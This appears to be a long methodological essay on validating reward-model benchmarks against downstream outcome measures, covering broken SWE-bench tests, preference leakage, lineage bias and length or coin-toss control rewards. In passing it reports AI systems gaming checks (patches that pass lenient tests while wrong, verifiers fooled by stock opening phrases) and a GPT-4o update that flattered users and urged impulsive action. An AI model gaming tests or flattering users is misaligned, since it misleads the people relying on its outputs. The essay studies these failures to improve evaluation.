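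SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software tasks drawn from real GitHub issues. A model has to change an existing codebase so that hidden tests pass, and the main problem is that these tests are too strict. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 16% of the full set.

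In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. In one task, they import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description doesn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't specify. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory, and that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors thought almost impossible. Memorisation is a separate problem for an outcome measure, because a model that has already seen a test in training may score better on it even after training with random rewards.

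OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit that found 15% to 24% of cases unsolvable.

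Other tests in SWE-bench Pro were too lenient and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. The best pass rate in the audit was 80.3%. If 30% of tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 points of that score, so at least ten points came from broken tasks.

A task that rejects every solution does little harm when validating a reward model benchmark, because it lowers all the scores equally. Lenient tests are more of a concern. Gupta and Joshi describe an attacker program that found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong for 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks. On tasks like these, a reward model that favours quick partial fixes could do as well as one that favours complete fixes.

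### Verifiers that accept wrong work

When answers vary too much for fixed rules, researchers often have a language model compare the response with the reference. This reintroduces a model's judgment, though the task is easier. Such verifiers can be easy to fool. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review, Llama-3-70B accepted responses consisting of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o accepted them 14.6% of the time. Model verifiers can also reject correct responses. AceMath-7B-RM, a maths reward model used as a verifier, rejected 39.2% of correct responses, though it accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones.

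As with model judges, the danger is greatest when a policy is trained against the verifier. A validation study normally uses the verifier only to score the result, which reduces the danger, but less so if the reward model was trained on the verifier's labels.

A program can also check its requirement perfectly and still pass a bad response. A response with no commas passes IFEval's comma rule even if it is useless. Malik and colleagues faced the same problem when they built the instruction-following part of RewardBench 2. They were unsure whether a poor response that obeys a constraint is better than a good one that breaks it, so they took all four responses to each prompt from the same model, to keep general quality similar, and dropped the constraints that damaged quality most.

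### RewardBench 2's best-of-N validation

Malik and colleagues tested a reward model benchmark against mostly checkable tasks in a best-of-N study, in which 113 reward models chose among 16 responses to each prompt. The responses came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. The seven evaluations were GSM8K, MATH, IFEval, HumanEval+, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks), PopQA (short factual questions) and AlpacaEval 2, the only one scored by a model judge.

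The overall correlation between benchmark score and average downstream score is 0.87. The usual 95% confidence interval is about 0.82 to 0.91, far narrower than the interval for PPE's nine reward models. The real uncertainty is greater because many of the 113 reward models were the researchers' own and shared base models and training data.

The results for individual sections are mostly encouraging. The benchmark's maths section predicted GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval+ especially well, the kind of specific agreement Campbell and Fiske looked for. However, the factuality section correlated most strongly with the overall downstream average, perhaps because spotting errors helps with almost every task.

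The links to IFEval and PopQA were weaker. Malik and colleagues note that these two also correlate less with the other downstream tasks, so they may measure more distinct abilities. Noise may also contribute, since the benchmark's instruction-following section has only 160 prompts, and a reward model with 40% accuracy on it has a standard error of about four points.

The wide range in reward model quality also raises the correlation. The paper lists individual best-of-N scores for 17 reward models, including three very poor ones deliberately trained on reversed preferences. The correlation is 0.92 for all 17 and 0.66 without those three. The 0.87 may fall similarly for a developer choosing among decent reward models.

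AlpacaEval 2 is one of seven evaluations, but it could account for more than a seventh of the differences in the average if its win rates vary more than the other scores. Averaging only the six checkable tasks would show how much of the 0.87 depends on the judge.

### Why the generator was weak

Malik and colleagues tried three stronger generators, the full version of Tulu 3 8B, Llama-3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5-7B Instruct, but rejected them because their responses were too often right. A reward model can affect the result only on prompts with both right and wrong responses to choose from.

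In the following invented example, reward model A picks a correct response on 60% of such mixed prompts and reward model B on 70%.

| Generator | All 16 right (%) | Mixed (%) | All 16 wrong (%) | Score with A (%) | Score with B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 20 | 60 | 20 | 56 | 62 |
| Stronger | 70 | 20 | 10 | 82 | 84 |

B is better than A by the same amount in both rows, but the gap in scores falls from six points to two. If we treat the two reward models' choices as independent, the gap over 500 prompts is about 2.6 standard errors with the weaker generator and 1.5 with the stronger one.

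Malik and colleagues found that scores on the different downstream tasks correlated strongly with each other across reward models with the weaker generator, but not with the stronger generators. When scores on tests of related skills don't correlate, noise is probably obscuring the differences between reward models.

Choosing the generator for this reason is sensible, but it limits what we can conclude from the 0.87. Developers usually want to improve a strong policy, whose mistakes may be subtler and harder for a reward model to catch. A study could instead keep the strong policy and use harder prompts. Frick and colleagues did something similar for the checkable part of PPE. They sampled 32 responses per prompt and generally dropped prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% were correct. This removed easy prompts and many on which the few correct answers were probably lucky guesses.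 A current validation study would need this kind of filter, since even Qwen3-8B has little room to improve on GSM8K.

### What checkable tasks leave out

No program can easily check whether advice is helpful, an explanation suits its reader or the tone is right. Most safety behaviour is also hard to check this way, because deciding whether to refuse a request takes judgment. RewardBench 2's overall score gives equal weight to six sections, and three of them (safety, staying on topic, and treating equally good answers alike) have no close counterpart among the seven downstream evaluations. Half of the benchmark score therefore has little direct support from the best-of-N study, whatever the overall correlation.

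Less obviously, tasks with checkable answers can penalise honesty. On PopQA, answering "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a confident mistake, so a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores better on average. A reward model that favours honest uncertainty would therefore look worse on this test than one that favours guessing. Programs that check only the final answer also give full credit for a right answer reached by bad reasoning.

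People also want more from a response than correctness. Frick and colleagues give this as the reason accuracy on human votes was the better predictor in the PPE experiment, writing that "correctness and human preference do not necessarily align". When they adjusted the Arena scores for style, the correlations for the vote-based measures fell slightly, while those for the correctness measures didn't change. This fits the idea that checkable answers depend less on style, although a slight change across nine reward models is weak evidence.

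A set of tasks with checkable answers is a fair outcome measure for reward models that developers will use to select or train for maths, code, short factual answers or explicit formatting requirements. The policy needs to get some answers right and some wrong, and the ranking of reward models should hold when a different program extracts the final answers. These tasks cover only part of what a general-purpose reward model is used for, so their results should appear in a separate column beside human votes on open-ended prompts. For a reward model that ranks counselling replies or decides when a refusal is appropriate, good results on these tasks would show little except that the policy has kept skills such as maths.

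## Finding what the benchmark and the outcome measure have in common

Any outcome measure may overlap with the benchmark. For example, the same people may have voted in both, or the same language model may have labelled the benchmark and judged the outcome. An auditor can find most of this overlap in papers and data documentation before anyone trains a policy. The auditor compares the two measures on prompts, labellers and judges, voters, response generators, training data, and lineage (the family of models from which a reward model or policy descends). An overlap raises the validation correlation only if it helps the same reward models on both measures, so the auditor also has to ask which reward models would benefit.

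### Prompts

Shared prompts are the easiest overlap to find, because a program can search for matching text. Frick and colleagues report that the first RewardBench took many of its pairs from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, though its makers checked the labels by hand. A study that validated RewardBench against AlpacaEval win rates would therefore use some of the same prompts in both the benchmark and the outcome measure.

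This matters mainly because the prompts are public, so developers can train on them or keep whichever version of a reward model handles them best. Those reward models would then do better on both measures than they would on new prompts. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for the ones they had trained themselves, which may mean that other developers had optimised for the older benchmark.

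RewardBench 2 took about 70% of its prompts from unreleased conversations between real users and chatbots. It also compared its prompts with twenty widely used downstream evaluations and made sure that none overlapped. A benchmark that passes this check can still share everything else on the list with its outcome measure.

Shared prompts also don't guarantee agreement. RM-Bench reuses RewardBench's prompts but varies the style and length of the responses. Malik and colleagues list the scores of 17 reward models on several benchmarks. If we leave out the three they trained on reversed preferences, RewardBench scores have a correlation of 0.69 with RM-Bench scores and 0.90 with scores on RewardBench 2, which mostly uses different prompts.

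### Labellers and judges

The next check is who decided which responses were better. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of more than 17,000 preference pairs labelled by a version of GPT-4 Turbo. For each prompt, the model listed up to five features a good response should have, then graded each response from 1 to 5 by how many it had. The researchers then paired responses with different grades.

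To validate the benchmark, Zhou and colleagues had reward models choose the best of five responses and scored the choices on three tests. MixEval-Hard has questions with known answers, Arena-Hard uses a model judge, and AdvBench measures safety against adversarial attacks. In describing the validation, they name these tests but not the models that scored the responses. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *Preference Leakage* that studies using Arena-Hard commonly rely on models such as GPT-4 both to generate data and to judge. If Zhou and colleagues did the same, one model family labelled their benchmark and scored part of the outcome. Naming the judge would show whether this happened, and rescoring the Arena-Hard responses with a judge from another family would show whether it affected the results.

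Zhou and colleagues left generative reward models, such as GPT-4o and Claude, out of the validation because so much AI feedback could accumulate bias, so it covers only the eight conventional reward models on their leaderboard. The leaderboard gives mixed evidence of favouritism. GPT-4o, a model related to the labeller, came first overall, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat it on helpfulness.

They also compared GPT-4 Turbo's labels with human choices on 200 pairs. The labels matched 75.4% of the choices for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness. However, the annotators had first read the features GPT-4 Turbo identified as important, along with five more from Claude 3 Opus, and picked the five they thought mattered most. This is a mild case of criterion contamination, because the labeller's criteria could influence the people checking its labels. A cleaner check would have shown annotators only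 the prompt and the two responses.

### Voters

When a benchmark and an outcome measure both rely on human votes, they may draw on the same group of voters. In PPE, both sets of voters came from Chatbot Arena, as did most of the training prompts. Frick and colleagues started from 50,000 Arena comparisons, which supplied the 16,038 votes in the preference test set and 7,000 of the 8,000 prompts for DPO. Visitors to the site then voted on the resulting policies.

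Frick and colleagues say that the other 1,000 training prompts were not in PPE, but they don't say this about the 7,000. If they drew the two samples independently, about a third or more of the 7,000 would also be in the test set. This overlap is probably not a serious problem, because the policies learned from the reward models' choices, not from the votes, and visitors typed new prompts when they compared the policies.

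The shared voters matter more. The test set records the choices of 6,120 people who chose to visit a particular website. Any taste they share with later visitors, such as a preference for assertive answers, can raise the correlation. To measure this effect, a team could have another group, such as paid specialists, vote on the same policies and see how far the correlation falls.

A failed ChatGPT update shows the harm that can come from relying on similar feedback for both training and testing. In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

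The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, OpenAI ran A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new model and compare their reactions with those of other users. The measures included the same kind of ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the results looked good. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to responses that agree with them, training on the ratings makes the model more agreeable, and the change then shows up as an improvement in the A/B tests.

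OpenAI's offline evaluations, which covered maths, coding, chat and personality, also generally looked good, but for a different reason. None of the evaluations it used to decide on releases specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers did warn that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to users' positive reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

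Thumbs-up ratings were probably only part of the cause. OpenAI says that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may together have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would reduce the overlap between the reward and the test if users' later judgments differ from their immediate reactions, but the same users would still supply both.

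### Response generators

A reward model can sometimes do well by favouring responses from a particular language model, without judging their quality. Suppose a benchmark pairs responses from strong and weak models. A reward model that scores the strong model's typical layout highly will often pick the correct response. The same preference helps if the outcome measure also has reward models choose among responses from different models, but it can't help when one policy writes all the candidates.

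Zhou and colleagues collected responses from 14 language models and prioritised pairs whose responses came from different models. In part of their validation, each of the five candidate responses also came from a different model. They used only small models of similar ability for this part because, with larger ones, reward models tended to favour responses from one specific model, which made the scores unreliable. In another part, a single model wrote all five responses. Comparing the correlations from the two parts gives some idea of how much this tendency contributes to them.

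Benchmark makers can remove the shortcut by taking all the responses to a prompt from one model. PPE does this for its checkable tasks, and RewardBench 2 does it for instruction following. For the factuality section of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues tried taking the four responses from one model and from a mix of models, and chose the mix. Reward models' scores correlated at more than 0.85 across the construction methods they tried, so mixing models probably gave no group of reward models a large advantage.

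### Training data and preference leakage

Overlaps that involve the reward models' training data are harder to find. For example, the language model that labeled the data may also judge the outcome.

Li and colleagues studied a simpler version of this problem, in which a language model writes training data for a student model and a related model then judges the student. They call the resulting inflation "preference leakage" and distinguish three ways in which the data generator and the judge can be related:

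- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, either because developers fine-tuned it from the other model or because they trained it on the other model's outputs.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. They started from versions without instruction tuning because that tuning might already have included another model's outputs. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the fine-tuned models against each other on prompts from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

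Let $w_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$. The preference leakage score for two models simplifies to

$$\mathrm{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{ii} - w_{ij}}{w_{ii} + w_{ij}} + \frac{w_{jj} - w_{ji}}{w_{jj} + w_{ji}}\right)$$

The score is zero if both judges give the same win rates. If each judge prefers its own student 62% of the time, each student wins 38% of the time under the other judge, and the score is 24%.

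The average score with GPT-4o and Gemini as judges was 23.6% for the Mistral students and 27.9% for the Qwen students. With Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%. With GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero for both. The score measures only disagreement between the judges, so it can't be used to detect a style that both overrate, and the near-zero result doesn't show that GPT-4o and Llama are unbiased.

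The next table gives the scores for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini in different settings. The last column converts each score into the win rate that a judge would give its own student if the students were equally good and the judges equally biased.

| Relation between data generator and judge | Training method | Leakage score (%) | Equivalent win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | Fine-tuning on its answers | 23.6 | 62 |
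| Generator trained on the judge's outputs, same prompts | Fine-tuning | 19.3 | 60 |
| Generator trained on the judge's outputs, new prompts | Fine-tuning | 22.3 | 61 |
| Same family, same series | Fine-tuning | 8.9 | 54 |
| Same family, older series | Fine-tuning | 2.8 | 51 |
| Same model | DPO on its choices between responses | 5.2 | 53 |

The bias is almost as strong when it passes through an intermediate model, so a team can't rule it out just by checking that the judge didn't write the training data. Leakage also rose steadily with the share of synthetic data in the training mix, with no threshold below which it disappeared. The low score for older series is weak reassurance because the judges in that test were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and older judges may be less consistent, which would also pull the score towards zero.

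Much of the leakage seems to come from style. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers to neutralise their style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to tell which of the three students wrote an answer was right 82.4% of the time. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as maths, and higher on writing and programming.

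Li and colleagues also used human votes as a reference, because disagreement between judges doesn't show which judge is wrong. They took pairs in which one response came from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna, and measured how much more often the judge wrongly favoured the student than its rival. The difference was 17.8 percentage points. Changing the judge's prompt didn't reduce it, but calibrating the judge on separate examples cut it to 7.3.

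### When the judge also labelled the reward model's data

In a validation study, leakage has to pass through more steps. The language model's labels train a reward model, the reward model selects a policy's outputs or trains the policy, and the language model judges the result. Li and colleagues didn't test this chain. Their DPO result is the best guide, because the language model in that experiment also chose between responses instead of writing text to imitate. An effect similar to the DPO result would be much smaller than 23.6%.

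An effect of this size could still change a ranking, because the policies in these studies are so similar. A leakage score of 5.2% is equivalent to a win rate of 52.6%, or a lead of about 18 points on Arena's scale. The standard deviation of the nine policies' scores in PPE was about 17 points. The comparison is rough, because people judged the PPE policies.

When some reward models were trained on labels from the model that judges the outcome, the effect on the validation correlation depends on who labelled the benchmark. Suppose GPT-4o judges the outcome, and half the reward models were trained on its labels and half on human labels. If GPT-4o also labelled the benchmark, the first half gain on both measures, which inflates the correlation. If people labelled the benchmark, the first half gain only on the outcome measure, so the correlation could fall and make a good benchmark look bad.

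The factuality section of RewardBench 2 comes close to the inflated case. GPT-4o provided the initial labels for that section, and it also labelled the 270,000 pairs in the Tulu preference data, which Malik and colleagues used to train many of their reward models. They trained reward models from five base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using either the Tulu data or a set of 80,000 pairs called Skywork. For each base model, the best reward model trained on Tulu scored between 8.5 and 12.9 points higher on factuality than its Skywork counterpart. Factuality was the only section where the Tulu models always scored higher, and the Skywork models had higher overall scores every time.

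The Tulu data's advantage may come from teaching reward models to spot errors better, or from teaching them GPT-4o's idea of what is accurate. To guard against the second possibility, Malik and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet pick the most accurate response to each prompt, and they discarded the roughly 30% of items on which it disagreed with GPT-4o. The factuality section also predicted the best-of-N results better than any other section, and six of the seven outcome tests don't use a model judge. The Tulu data therefore probably teaches reward models something about spotting errors. Relabelling a sample of the items by hand would show how much of the advantage remains.

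A reward model's training data can also overlap with the prompts used to train the policy. Malik and colleagues ran PPO on prompts from the Tulu preference data, so the reward models trained on that data had an advantage on those prompts. Six of these reward models produced policies with average downstream scores from 59.5 to 60.7. Two reward models from the same base model, but trained only on the Skywork data, had higher benchmark scores than all six, yet their policies scored 57.0 and 58.5. In this case, the overlap made the benchmark look worse at predicting PPO results.

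### Lineage

Model judges tend to prefer their own outputs, and Malik and colleagues found a similar tendency in reward models. For each of 977 prompts, they had reward models descended from Tulu, Llama and Qwen rank responses from eight language models. The reward models from each family ranked that family's responses higher than the other reward models did. All the reward models ranked the same responses, so differences in quality between the language models can't explain this result.

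The preference for the base model's family was slight but statistically significant, and it remained when Malik and colleagues compared only reward models with the same training data. Training data had a separate effect. Reward models trained on the Tulu data favored Tulu's responses more than those trained on the Skywork data did, which is unsurprising because the Tulu data includes responses from a Tulu model.

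A reward model's preference for responses from its own model family can affect its score on a benchmark that mixes responses from several models. A Llama-based reward model will score slightly higher if more of the preferred responses come from Llama. The preference can't affect a best-of-N test in which one model writes every response, because it applies equally to all the candidates. When such a test is used to validate the benchmark, the preference adds error only to the benchmark and tends to lower the validation correlation. It could raise the correlation if both measures mix responses from the same families.

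Lineage matters in a different way under PPO, where the three highest-scoring reward models barely improved a policy that came from a different fine-tuned model than they did. Malik and colleagues repeated those runs with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting policy, but the gap remained. They advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own model instead of using the published reward model directly.

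Choosing a judge from an unrelated family may not make the two measures independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examined how often pairs of models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Two related Llama models did so 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, did so 99.87% of the time. More accurate models also tended to have more strongly correlated errors, so it may be hard to find a judge that is both accurate and independent.

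*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. A surprising event makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction, so some correlation is unavoidable, and the figure shouldn't be applied to judges of written responses. Still, GPT-4o and Claude had the highest correlation of the three pairs, at 0.82, despite coming from different companies. An audit should therefore treat a judge from another provider as only less likely to share a bias, and use human votes or checkable answers to find out whether it does.

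### When overlap is legitimate

A benchmark needs some overlap with the outcome measure to be relevant. If the goal is to please Arena's visitors, PPE should share voters with its outcome measure, and the sharing is no reason to trust the correlation of 0.77 less. For a developer with other users in mind, the same overlap makes the correlation weaker evidence.

Whether an overlap is harmful depends on what the benchmark is claimed to measure or predict. One test is whether the benchmark would still predict the outcome if the shared element were replaced with another that serves the same purpose. A benchmark meant to measure mathematical ability should still predict results on a different set of maths problems, so it can share a subject with the outcome measure but not the problems themselves. A benchmark meant to predict helpfulness should still do so when a different competent judge is used.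 Sharing a judge such as GPT-4o is much harder to defend than sharing human voters, because few developers build products to satisfy GPT-4o.

An advantage from shared lineage can be legitimate too. A reward model that works well only with Tulu policies is still useful to someone training one, and Malik and colleagues measured that advantage mostly on tasks with checkable answers. The result becomes misleading if a paper presents it as evidence about reward models in general.

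The GPT-4o update fails this test. OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour explicitly discourage sycophancy, so the company needed at least one measure that a flattering answer couldn't improve. Users' ratings would have been suitable as both the reward and the evaluation if OpenAI had wanted only immediate approval.

### The audit applied to RewardBench 2

The table shows the audit of RewardBench 2's best-of-N validation, in which benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average of seven downstream tests. The aim was to predict how well reward models select responses across a range of skills, so agreement that depends on GPT-4o's preferences or on the Tulu model family would count as harmful.

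| Element | Benchmark | Best-of-N validation | Overlap and how to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 70% unreleased user prompts; the rest from a safety dataset or written by the researchers | Seven public tests | None found in a comparison with twenty evaluations |
| Labellers and judges | GPT-4o and Claude for factuality; GPT-4o with human checks for safety; mainly programs or human checks elsewhere | Programs and answer keys for six tests; a model judge for AlpacaEval 2 | Possible between GPT-4o's labels and AlpacaEval 2; recalculate the correlation without AlpacaEval 2 |
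| Voters | None | None | None |
| Response generators | 20 models, including Tulu 3 8B | Tulu 3 8B SFT writes every response | Related models, but a reward model can't gain by favouring one author when there is only one |
| Training data | Many reward models learned from GPT-4o's labels, and GPT-4o also labelled factuality | The same reward models choose among responses from a Tulu model, and their training data includes Tulu responses | Likely to matter; calculate the correlation separately for each set of training data |
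| Lineage | Reward models slightly favour their own family's responses | Many reward models descend from the same family as the generator | Uncertain; repeat the test with a generator from another family |

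## Testing outcome measures with rewards that carry no information about quality

An audit of papers and data documentation can find only documented overlaps, whereas a control reward tests the outcome measure itself. The team runs its usual pipeline for comparing reward models, but replaces the reward model with something that carries no information about quality, such as response length or a coin toss. If the resulting policy scores nearly as well as one trained with a real reward model, a good score on that outcome measure is poor evidence that a reward model gives better responses higher rewards.

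If the real reward model ties with the uninformative control, the outcome measure may be giving credit for something other than quality, or the reward model may be no better than the control. Adding a reward known to be good, such as the answer key on maths problems, can separate these explanations. If that reward also scores no better than a random one, the problem is in the outcome measure.

### Length as the only reward

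Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, ran this test with three sets of comparisons. WebGPT has human judgments of long answers to general questions. Stack has pairs of answers to technical questions from StackExchange, ranked by upvotes. RLCD has conversations in which a language model wrote both responses, one prompted to be helpful and the other unhelpful.

For each dataset, they trained a reward model and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA policy with PPO. They then repeated the PPO training with a reward based only on the response's length in tokens:

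$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

This reward reaches its maximum of 1 when the response has exactly $L$ tokens. The target $L$ was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A simpler comparison method sampled eight responses from the starting policy and kept the longest. AlpacaFarm's simulated human annotators, which are built on OpenAI models, then compared each policy with the starting policy on 500 prompts. The table gives win rates, with average length in tokens in brackets.

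| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length reward, no drift penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight responses | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

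The length reward's win rate was within two points of the learned reward model's on every dataset. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so none of these differences is detectable. On held-out comparisons, the learned reward models were 61.5% accurate on WebGPT, 70% on Stack and 80% on RLCD, but even the RLCD model had no visible advantage over counting tokens.

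A preference for long answers among the judges would explain the result only on Stack, where the longest of eight responses did almost as well as PPO. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight were longer than the length-trained policy's responses, but their win rate was barely different from the starting policy's. PPO with the length reward must have changed something besides length.

Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting policy (the KL penalty) is responsible. Repeating a sentence is an easy way to reach a length target, but repetitive text is unlikely under the starting policy, so the penalty discourages it. The policy may then have to reach the target by writing fuller descriptions. Without the penalty, the RLCD responses became much longer while their win rate fell from 64% to 51%, which fits this idea. This remains a hypothesis because the experiment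 didn't measure how informative the responses were.

If the hypothesis is right, the length-trained policy may really have given better answers, and the judges may have been right to prefer them. The result would still be a problem for a validation study, because the outcome measure couldn't distinguish a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons from a formula with one parameter.

The learned reward models are part of the problem, and the one for WebGPT was in effect another length reward. When Singhal and colleagues compared responses of similar length before and after PPO, only 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

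These results are from 2023 and come from a small policy and early model judges, so the win rates are weak evidence about current systems. The experiment takes few resources to repeat, and a team that uses a model judge as its outcome measure should repeat it with its own policy and judge.

### The same control on the benchmark

Researchers can also score a control reward on the benchmark itself. Frick and colleagues did this in PPE with NaiveVerbosityModel, which favours the longer response. The table compares it with the nine reward models that they later used to train policies.

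| PPE measure | NaiveVerbosityModel | Range of the nine reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on human votes (%) | 59.8 | 56.6–66.6 |
| Accuracy on checkable answers, mean of five tests (%) | 46 | 56–69 |
| Rank correlation with voters' ranking of 20 language models | 0.34 | 0.69–0.95 |

Choosing the longer response predicted human votes better than three of the nine reward models did, including Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. On checkable answers, it did slightly worse than chance and worse than all nine models. The gap suggests that length alone provides much of the information a reward model needs to predict votes, but doesn't help it find correct answers.

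But a low score on votes doesn't mean that a reward model is biased towards length. Frick and colleagues also report accuracy on the pairs in which voters preferred the shorter response. Nemotron had the highest accuracy of any reward model or model judge on those pairs, at 62.7%, compared with 39.2% for Starling-RM-34B. Yet the policy trained with Nemotron finished last of the nine on Arena. Across the nine reward models, accuracy on these pairs has a correlation of −0.36 with Arena score. That is too weak to mean much with nine points, but a negative correlation is what one would expect if Arena's voters preferred longer responses.

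The mean of 46% on checkable answers also hides a large bias toward shorter responses in MBPP-Plus, where the longer response to a Python task was the correct one in only 31% of pairs. A reward that always preferred the shorter response would score about 69% there, higher than all but one of the reward models and model judges that Frick and colleagues tested. The exception scored 74%. A length control should test a preference for shorter responses as well as for longer ones, even when a program does the scoring.

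Frick and colleagues did not train a policy with NaiveVerbosityModel. Adding one as a tenth policy would have shown how much of the 44-point range in Arena scores a preference for length could produce. A score near the top would have made a shared bias toward length a much more plausible explanation for the 0.77 correlation between PPE and Arena, while a score no better than the base model's would have made it an unlikely one.

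### Coin tosses on maths problems

This kind of failure can also appear on checkable tasks, though they seem safer from it. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a random reward, which shouldn't teach a policy to get more answers right, sometimes appears to do so. They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program gives a reward of 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. They then replaced this reward with weaker signals and kept everything else the same.

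The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths, which began with an accuracy of 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earns the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) | Share of the gain from correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 100% |
| The starting policy's most common answer | 27.1 | 93% |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 83% |
| A coin toss | 21.4 | 74% |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 | 47% |

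MATH-500 can still separate the true reward from the coin-toss reward here, because the 7.7-point gap between them is about 2.8 standard errors, ignoring variation between training runs. But training with reward models that are better than chance and worse than the answer key would probably produce scores within that gap, which leaves little room to rank several of them.

The result depended on the policy. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or nothing from the uninformative rewards, and some got worse. OLMo 2 did improve substantially when rewarded for correct answers. The same test can therefore be a usable outcome measure for one policy and a poor one for another.

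Much of the gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B came from writing Python code more often. Before training, the model wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run it. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. After training with rewards assigned by coin toss, it used code in up to 95.6% of its answers. Shao and colleagues produced a similar effect without training by making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy by 15.0 points. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

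### Competing explanations

It is still unclear how random rewards could push a policy towards its better method. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which are not mutually exclusive.

*Clipping.* Shao and colleagues trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of $G$ responses to each prompt and gives response $i$ an advantage of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

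GRPO makes the policy more likely to produce responses with positive advantages and less likely to produce those with negative ones. With random rewards, the expected advantage is zero, so these changes should cancel out on average. But GRPO also clips its updates, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a fixed proportion. If that proportion is 20%, a token with a probability of 80% can rise by 16 percentage points before clipping takes effect, while one with a probability of 5% can rise by only one. Shao and colleagues argue that this asymmetry strengthens the policy's existing tendencies. When they removed clipping, the robust gain disappeared, although individual runs varied widely and some still improved by chance.

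Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. They derive limits on the clipping effect and conclude that it is too small to provide a useful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes the policy's outputs less varied, which doesn't by itself make them more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, but note that Oertell and colleagues found inconsistent results and that performance sometimes fell.

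MATH-500 is public, so its problems may have contaminated Qwen's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models only the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems released after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none word for word and answered 2.0% correctly.

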